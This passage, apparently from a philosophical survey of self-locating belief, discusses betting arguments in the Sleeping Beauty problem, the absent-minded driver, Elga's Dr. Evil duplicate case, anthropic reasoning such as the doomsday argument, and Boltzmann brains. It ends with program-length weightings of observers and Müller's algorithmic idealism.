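Evidential halfers may also be vulnerable to a Dutch book. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, describes a variant in which evidential reasoners lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument assumes that Beauty treats her choice as evidence of what she would do at wakings where her information is different but symmetrical, for instance with two colours swapped. An evidential reasoner could reject this assumption, but it would be odd to do so while still treating her choice as evidence about wakings where her information is exactly the same.

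The strongest betting result for thirders applies to *additive* games, in which the payoffs from separate wakings add up. Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that in these games a thirder who follows causal decision theory always does as well as possible, judged from Sunday, while a halfer who follows it sometimes does not. He doubts that this settles what Beauty should believe, because in other games people can act strangely for reasons unrelated to their credences.

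### Betting a share of one's wealth

Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, thinks that these arguments use the wrong measure of success. Suppose Beauty goes through the experiment many times and at each waking can stake a fraction b of her wealth on tails at even odds. Staking everything maximises her expected wealth, but it ruins her the first time the coin lands heads. The *Kelly criterion* instead tells a gambler to stake the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. One experiment with heads and one with tails multiply Beauty's wealth by

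(1 − b)(1 + b)²

This is largest at b = 1/3, where her wealth grows by about 19 per cent over the two experiments.

A thirder chooses the same stake when she wakes, because she maximises ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b), a constant multiple of the logarithm of the growth formula. Abramowitz also proves that no Dutch book can be made against a thirder who accepts only bets that increase her expected rate of growth, but that one can be made against a halfer. For example, a halfer would accept a bet at each waking that raises her wealth by a half after heads and lowers it by just under a third after tails. Combined with a suitable bet on Sunday, these bets leave her slightly poorer after heads and about 11 per cent poorer after tails.

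The argument improves on the earlier ones by accounting for ruin, but it has the same gap. Abramowitz's halfer evaluates each bet by itself, as a causal reasoner does. An evidential halfer would expect to bet twice after tails and would maximise ½ log(1 − b) + ½ × 2 log(1 + b). This is the formula for Sunday, so she would also stake a third of her wealth, and she would reject the harmful bet that Abramowitz's halfer accepts. An evidential thirder would stake three-fifths, and her wealth would grow by only 2.4 per cent over the same two experiments. The same two pairs of credence and decision theory therefore still agree with the best policy under the new measure of success.

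### Deciding without a credence

Armstrong concludes that Beauty should decide what to do without first choosing a credence. His *anthropic decision theory* uses only the coin's ordinary probabilities, her goals, and the fact that her identical copies will choose alike. He regards it as a version of updateless decision theory for problems about one's own location.

He begins with principles that he thinks most people will accept. One is that an agent can commit herself to a later choice, unless her later self will have forgotten the commitment or will want something different. So on Sunday, Beauty can decide how much she will pay for tickets each time she wakes. People whom a machine creates after a coin toss can't commit beforehand, because they don't exist yet. For them he uses another principle, that if two problems offer identical agents the same choices, with the same consequences and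 probabilities, the agents should make the same choices in both, however the problems came about.

In this theory, the right price depends on how much Beauty cares about her other wakings, or a created person about their copy. Someone who wants the greatest total gain for everybody the machine creates should pay up to 2/3 for a ticket, by the same calculation as on Sunday. Someone who wants the greatest average gain counts the two winning tickets after tails as one. Buying at price x then has an expected value of ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), so they should pay at most 1/2. If each person cares only about themselves, the answer depends on what "themselves" means, and Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness that lead to different decisions.

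This explains why betting arguments for a particular credence are inconclusive. They rest on the unstated assumption that Beauty values money equally at every waking and adds up the amounts. But Elga's question is still open, because his argument uses no bets and Beauty can wonder how the coin landed even when nothing depends on it. Armstrong would answer that the best reasons for having exact credences at all come from betting and long-run frequencies, and that both fail here. That is convincing if a credence is only a guide to action. But if it also measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, as Ackermans holds, then a theory of what to pay for bets does not replace it.

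### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 article is best known for a related problem in which the agent's choice determines whether he faces the same choice again. A driver has to pass two exits on his way home. They look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux* (2017) credits the game theorist Kuhn with introducing the general problem of choosing with imperfect recall.

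| What he does | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Leaves at the first exit | 0 |
| Leaves at the second exit (home) | 4 |
| Passes both exits | 1 |

He can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because he can't tell them apart. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He does better by continuing with some probability p at each exit. The plan is then worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

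which is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Suppose he sets out with this plan and reaches an exit. He passes the first exit on two drives in three, so out of every five times that he reaches an exit, three are at the first and two are at the second. His credence that he is at the first is therefore 3/5, if he counts arrivals at exits as thirders count wakings. He now considers switching to a new probability p from here on. If he is at the first exit, this is worth 4p − 3p², and if he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. The average is

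⅗(4p − 3p²) + ⅖(4 − 3p)

Keeping p at 2/3 gives 1.6, while p = 1/3 gives 1.8. He seems to have a reason to change his plan, although he has learned nothing he did not expect when he made it. Changing it would hurt him, since a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both exits averages only 1.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in 1997, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, that the calculation gives the driver too much control. At an exit, he can decide only what to do there. If he is at the first exit, he will decide again at the second, without remembering any change of plan. So he should compare his options here while assuming that he follows the original plan at the other exit:

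- If he continues and this is the first exit, he can expect ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2 from the second. If this is the second exit, he gets 1. The average is ⅗ × 2 + ⅖ × 1 = 1.6.
- If he leaves, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second. The average is ⅖ × 4 = 1.6.

The two options are equally good, so he has no reason to change his plan. The calculation that misled him resembles the evidential thirder's, because it both uses a credence that counts every arrival and assumes that changing his choice here changes it at the next exit too.

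*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) classes this way of testing a plan as causal decision theory and reports that at least one plan passes the test in every game with imperfect recall. It also notes that the changes the test considers may not be available as plans. A driver who always left at the first opportunity would know that any exit he reached was the first. He would conclude that he should continue past it and leave at the next one to get home, but he could not have planned to do that.

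A plan can pass the test without being the best one. In the game with the red and green buttons, always pressing red passes, because pressing green just once would earn nothing, but always pressing green pays twice as much. Aumann, Hart and Perry therefore have the driver choose his plan before he sets out, when he can compare whole plans, and use the calculation at the exit only to check that he will have no reason to abandon it.

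## Duplicates and brains formed by chance

Sleeping Beauty cannot tell Monday from Tuesday because a drug has erased her memory. Someone with a perfect memory can be in much the same position if another person has exactly the same memories. If a mind is a physical arrangement, somebody could copy it, or particles could fall into the same arrangement by chance.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message that it has built a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. The force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise.

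The force cannot reach the moon, so Dr. Evil himself is safe. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should surrender anyway, because he can't tell whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup. He remembers growing up as an evil mastermind, but so does Dup. So he should think he is equally likely to be either, and carrying out his plans is not worth an even chance of being tortured.

Elga's general principle of indifference is that similar *centred worlds* deserve equal credence. A centred world is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it, and it represents being that person at that time. Two centred worlds are *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them could not tell their situations apart. So if you learned that this world contains many brains in vats with exactly your experiences, you should think you are probably one of them. The principle does not require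 you to take seriously the idea that nothing exists except your own brain in a vat, since that would be a different possible world.

Elga argues for the principle with a thought experiment about a man named Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and he and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable situations. The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, but they duplicate Al however it lands.

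1. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should still be 0.1, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. If he then learned that he was Al, it should stay at 0.1, because the researchers make the duplicate either way.
3. Suppose he learned instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga argues that his credence in heads should again be 0.1. To show this, he imagines that the researchers let only Al wake after heads and only the duplicate wake after tails, and put the other into a coma. Whoever wakes has exactly this information. Somebody was going to wake with these experiences however the coin landed, so waking is no evidence about the coin.
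4. By step 2, "tails and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al". By step 3, so is "tails and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, at 0.45 each. "Heads and I am Al" gets 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads and I am the duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is 0.45 + 0.05 = 1/2.

Elga is somewhat uncomfortable with where this leads. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with brains in vats that share his experiences, and arranging to torture any that surrender. With 98 of them, he would have only a 1 per cent chance of being Dup and a 98 per cent chance of being one of the brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The force could respond by making thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil could then make millions more.

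### Ignorance and even odds

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that the principle requires treating ignorance as knowledge of the odds. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. John Maynard Keynes pointed out that nobody has a comparable basis for assigning a probability to a European war or to the price of copper in twenty years. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil's question is more like Keynes's examples. He would represent Dr. Evil's state of mind by a range of probabilities, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.8 for each possibility, which treats the two alike without assigning either a probability of 1/2.

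This leads him to reject step 3. He compares Al to Jane, whose friend Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows nothing about the horses. At first, her credence that the die landed on 2 is 1/6. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won the race. She has no idea how likely horse 2 was to win, so her credence about the die becomes vague too. When Al wakes in the version with the coma, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. His credence in heads may similarly spread from 0.1 into a range.

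Step 3 is also very close to the conclusion it is meant to support. If Al thought his memories made him twice as likely to be Al as the duplicate, his credence in heads after escaping the coma would be (0.1 × 2)/(0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1), or about 0.18. He gets 0.1 only if he already treats the two possibilities as equally likely. Elga can reply that the duplicate has the same memories, so the memories favour neither possibility. That is a good reply, but it relies directly on the symmetry between Al and the duplicate, so the coin adds little to the argument.

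The range doesn't help Dr. Evil much in practice. If he would surrender to avoid a 20 per cent chance of torture, he should surrender whichever probability in the range is right.

Weatherson's other objection concerns infinity. Suppose Dr. Evil makes infinitely many copies of a woman named Morgan, makes them all immortal, and wipes their memories every fifty years. Each has her copy number on her left leg and the number of times she has lost her memory on her right leg, both in invisible ink. If the number on Morgan's left leg is 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible numbers on her right leg are no larger, so if she gives each equal credence, she must be certain that the number on her right leg is larger. The same holds for any number on her left leg. But if she starts with her right leg, the same reasoning makes her certain that the number on her left leg is larger. Equal credence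 therefore works badly in an infinite universe, which some cosmologists think we live in.

### When theories disagree about how many observers exist

Elga's principle compares people within one world, so it gives no way to choose between a world with few observers and a world with many. Nick Bostrom illustrates this choice with the story of the *presumptuous philosopher*. Two theories fit the evidence equally well, but one implies that there are 10²⁴ observers and the other 10³⁶. Physicists plan an experiment to decide between them. A philosopher says the experiment is unnecessary, because under the self-indication assumption, which has you reason as if you were picked at random from all possible observers, the second theory is already a trillion times as likely as the first. Even if the experiment gave a result that was a million times likelier under the first theory, the philosopher would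 still favour the second by a million to one.

The self-sampling assumption, which has you reason as if you were picked from the observers who actually exist, avoids this but leads to the *doomsday argument*. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and both seem equally likely at first. Your chance of being roughly the 100 billionth person is a thousand times greater if the total is 200 billion, so you should be almost sure that humanity will end fairly soon. Self-indication cancels this by making the larger total a thousand times as likely to begin with.

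*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) describes a similar problem that James Hartle and Mark Srednicki found. Suppose there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in Jupiter's atmosphere. If they exist, a randomly chosen observer in the solar system has less than a 1 per cent chance of being one of the 8 billion humans. By self-sampling, the fact that you are human therefore lowers the probability that the creatures exist from 50 per cent to below 1 per cent, even though nobody has looked at Jupiter.

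Carroll prefers Radford Neal's rule that you should compare yourself only with observers who have exactly your data, including your apparent memories. Jovians do not have your data, so under this rule your being human is not evidence against their existence. The rule still includes exact duplicates in the comparison, however they came to exist, because they have the same data as you.

### Why chance might produce most observers

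In the 1890s, Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the universe might be in thermal equilibrium, its most disordered state, and that we live in a region that has become orderly by chance. The probability that entropy, a measure of disorder, falls by ΔS through chance is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so small fluctuations are far more common than large ones. Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that physicists in such a universe should expect the most disordered surroundings compatible with their existence. The extreme case is a *Boltzmann brain*, a lone brain that forms by chance, has false memories, and soon falls apart.

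On a planet warmed by a star, brains are far more likely to evolve than to form by chance. But in a universe that starts from equilibrium, the planet and star would first have to form by chance, which is much less likely than a single brain forming that way.

Astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. If so, the universe will eventually empty out but keep a tiny temperature of about 10⁻³³ electronvolts. Carroll estimates how often brains would form if such a universe behaved like a gas at that temperature. A brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, with a total energy of about 10³³ electronvolts. Dividing the energy by the temperature gives a fall in entropy of about 10⁶⁶, so brains form at a rate of about e^(−10⁶⁶). The rate is so small that measuring it per second or per year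 makes no practical difference. He then compares two universes the size of the one we can observe.

| | Lasts 10¹⁸ seconds | Lasts e^(10¹²²) seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary observers | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ |
| Boltzmann brains | Almost certainly none | About e^(10¹²²) |

The first universe lasts roughly as long as ours has so far. Physicists disagree about whether ours will come to resemble the second. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space would settle into a quantum state in which nothing ever happens, so no brains would form. Empty space might also decay into a different state first. Some cosmologists use the comparison to test their models. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026), for example, limits the length of each cycle in an oscillating universe by requiring ordinary observers to outnumber Boltzmann brains.

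Observing your surroundings does not settle whether you are a fluctuation. In the long-lived universe, for example, most observers who remember detecting radiation from the Big Bang with a radio telescope are fluctuations with a false memory of doing so.

### Rejecting the cosmology or only the belief

Suppose a physicist concludes from her data that, among all the beings in the universe with her experiences, Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary people. By the principle of indifference, she should think she is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. But if she is one, her memories of learning physics formed by chance, and she has no reason to believe the theory that led her to this conclusion. Carroll calls such a theory *cognitively unstable*, because nobody can believe it and also believe they have good reasons for it.

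Carroll concludes that cosmologists should reject these theories by giving them a prior probability of zero, or nearly zero. He also rejects the milder response of accepting the cosmology and assuming that one is not a Boltzmann brain. He argues that this response favours observers whose memories are true, and observers cannot check whether theirs are.

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that the instability is an illusion. Suppose you swallow a pill from an aspirin bottle and then read on the label that it contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random labels. Believing the label seems to remove your reason to believe it. But if you were certain beforehand that you could see those words only if you had taken the drug, then seeing them proves that you took it, even though your eyesight is unreliable and just happens to be right this time.

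Elga then applies ordinary Bayesian reasoning to Boltzmann brains. If the indifference principle is false, you can consistently believe that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains and that you are an ordinary human. If the principle is true, you would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain in such a universe. But Boltzmann brains probably have a much wider range of experiences than humans, so few of them would have experiences as orderly as yours. As an invented example, suppose your evidence has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ for an ordinary human in a small universe and 10⁻⁵⁰ for a Boltzmann brain in a large one. Your evidence then favours the small universe by 10³⁰ to 1, even if your astronomical data seem to suggest a large one.

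So whether to reject the cosmology or only the belief depends on whether indifference is true. Elga's approach is better than Carroll's because it needs no special ban on unstable theories. But it assumes something close to self-sampling, as Elga acknowledges. Self-indication would favour the large universe because it has a huge number of observers, and the small universe would lose its advantage.

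### Which moments to take as known

*Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) traces much of the dispute to a hidden choice of the moments at which the universe's entropy is taken as known. The paper describes that entropy as a random process that follows the same rules forwards and backwards in time. Inferring anything about the past from these rules requires making this choice, which the rules do not determine.

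| Moment at which entropy is taken as known | What probably follows |
| --- | --- |
| Now | Entropy was higher in the past, and our memories are false |
| Just after the Big Bang | Entropy has been rising ever since |
| The year 1000 | Entropy has been rising since then, but was higher before |
| Now and just after the Big Bang | We are not Boltzmann brains, though entropy might have been falling very recently |

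The first row is the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, and the second leads to the second law of thermodynamics, that entropy tends to increase. The third row is a problem for Carroll's argument. Someone who thinks that the world emerged from a fluctuation in the year 1000 can still trust the records of every modern physics experiment, so the belief is not cognitively unstable and can't be rejected on that ground. A fluctuation of that size would be far rarer than one that produces a single brain, so counting observers doesn't support the belief.

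Wolpert and his colleagues argue that we should treat as known every entropy value we have good reason to believe, including both the present value and the one just after the Big Bang. But this reasoning is circular. We learn about the Big Bang from present records, we trust records because of the second law, and we believe the second law because of records. Wolpert and his colleagues conclude that no one can settle the matter from data alone, and that everyone has to start by assuming that some records are reliable.

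The case for thinking that one is a Boltzmann brain relies on records of physics experiments. It would be arbitrary to trust those records and distrust the ones that point to an orderly Big Bang. This is a reason to reject the belief that one is a Boltzmann brain, but it doesn't show that such brains will never exist. A universe could begin in an orderly state, produce us, and still fill up with Boltzmann brains in the distant future.

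### Weighting observers by program length

Another response is to weight observers unequally. A proposal called UDASSA (for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption") gives each observer a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs that observer's experiences. This is Solomonoff's prior applied to observers. The program usually contains a description of the world's laws and, like a bridge hypothesis, an address that picks out the observer.

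The presumptuous philosopher's theory then loses its advantage. If a theory has a trillion times as many observers, each needs an address about 40 bits longer. This divides each observer's weight by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, so the total weight stays roughly the same. The doomsday argument also fails if the address is a person's place in the birth order, because writing "100 billionth" takes about 37 bits however many people come later.

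For Boltzmann brains, suppose the address gives a place and a time. About 320 bits can pick out one cubic centimetre and one second from the first 10¹⁸ seconds of the observable universe. The first Boltzmann brain would probably appear so much later that its address would need around 10⁶⁶ bits. The number of later brains does not make up for this, because each extra bit doubles the number of places that addresses can specify but halves the weight of each.

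The proposal conflicts with Elga's principle. It implies that if Dr. Evil's address is one bit shorter than Dup's, he should think he is twice as likely to be Dr. Evil as Dup, although nothing in his experience supports this.

Program lengths also depend on the programming language. If a 100-bit program can translate between two languages, the weights they give can differ by a factor of up to about 2¹⁰⁰. A change of 100 bits is trivial compared with the difference between 320 bits and 10⁶⁶ bits, so the conclusion about Boltzmann brains still holds. But it could completely change the answer in the Dr. Evil case, because a language with a short word for the moon would give more weight to being Dr. Evil, and one with a short word for the laboratory would give more weight to being Dup.

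The weighting is hard to justify. Scientists prefer simple theories when choosing between rivals that can't all be true. But Dr. Evil knows that both addresses are occupied, and it is unclear why the shorter one should be more likely to be his. A supporter could reply that Morgan's infinitely many copies can't all get the same positive weight, while weights based on program length have a finite total. This is a reason to weight the copies unequally, but many other unequal weightings would also have a finite total.

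### Starting from the observer's state

The physicist Markus Müller goes further and leaves the external world out of his starting assumptions. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate his theory, *algorithmic idealism*, which Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher, opposes. In its simplest version, an observer at a given moment is a string of bits x, which covers everything about the observer's state, conscious or not. The next state adds a bit b, with probability

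P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x)

where P is a normalised form of Solomonoff's prior. Roughly, the observer is more likely to move to a state that is easier to compress. Müller doesn't suppose that a computer somewhere is running these programs. He treats the formula as a basic law about what happens to observers.

An apparent world then emerges. If a K-bit program can simulate a world's effects on an observer, the probability is at least 2^(−K) that the observer's experiences will follow that world's probabilities in the long run. This lower bound is highest for simple worlds. Other people in such a world will usually experience what you see them experience, as long as their states are much more complex than the rules that describe how those states change.

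On this theory, you are neither an ordinary human nor a Boltzmann brain, even if both contain your pattern. Müller compares this to the number five, which is not the fingers of either hand. You can still ask what you will experience next. Suppose the next 100 bits of an ordinary life take only 10 bits to describe given your past, while the experience of a disintegrating brain is noise that takes all 100. The ordinary future is then about 2⁹⁰ times as likely. The number of Boltzmann brains does not affect this ratio, so Müller concludes that cosmologists cannot use that number to reject a theory.

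McQueen asks what these probabilities are probabilities of. Suppose you are talking to a relative who makes an unlikely transition and experiences disintegration, while you see her carry on as usual. If a self has moved from one pattern to another, it is unclear who you are still talking to. If selves are only chains of connected patterns, something must connect the patterns, and Müller's theory has no external world that could. Müller replies that the theory does not need selves, because an observer can use the probabilities to know what to expect and there is equal reason to consider every resulting pattern conscious. He agrees that the meaning of the probabilities needs more work.

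McQueen also suggests that a Boltzmann brain's state might contain traces of its chaotic surroundings, as an insect's nervous system might register the edge of a table before the insect falls off. The brain's disintegration would then be predictable, and therefore likely. Müller answers that almost all Boltzmann brains have states unrelated to their surroundings. This answer is plausible for brains that form by chance, but it does not explain how observers who know only part of their own state should make predictions.

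Müller accepts a prediction only if it holds for every choice of universal programming language. This works for large differences and long histories, but it gives Dr. Evil no definite probability. He and Dup have the same pattern, so he can't wonder which of them he is, only whether he will experience torture. Neither future is obviously easier to compress, so the choice of language could determine which is more probable.

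Müller supports his weighting by pointing out that it predicts a simple, lawful world like the one we observe. Ordinary physics also describes such a world, and in much more detail. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) noted that Müller's theory did not yet attempt to derive the known laws of motion. The theory's distinctive predictions are about what someone should expect to experience after being copied or simulated. These are hard to test because each copy will report a different outcome, and an outside observer will find every report true.
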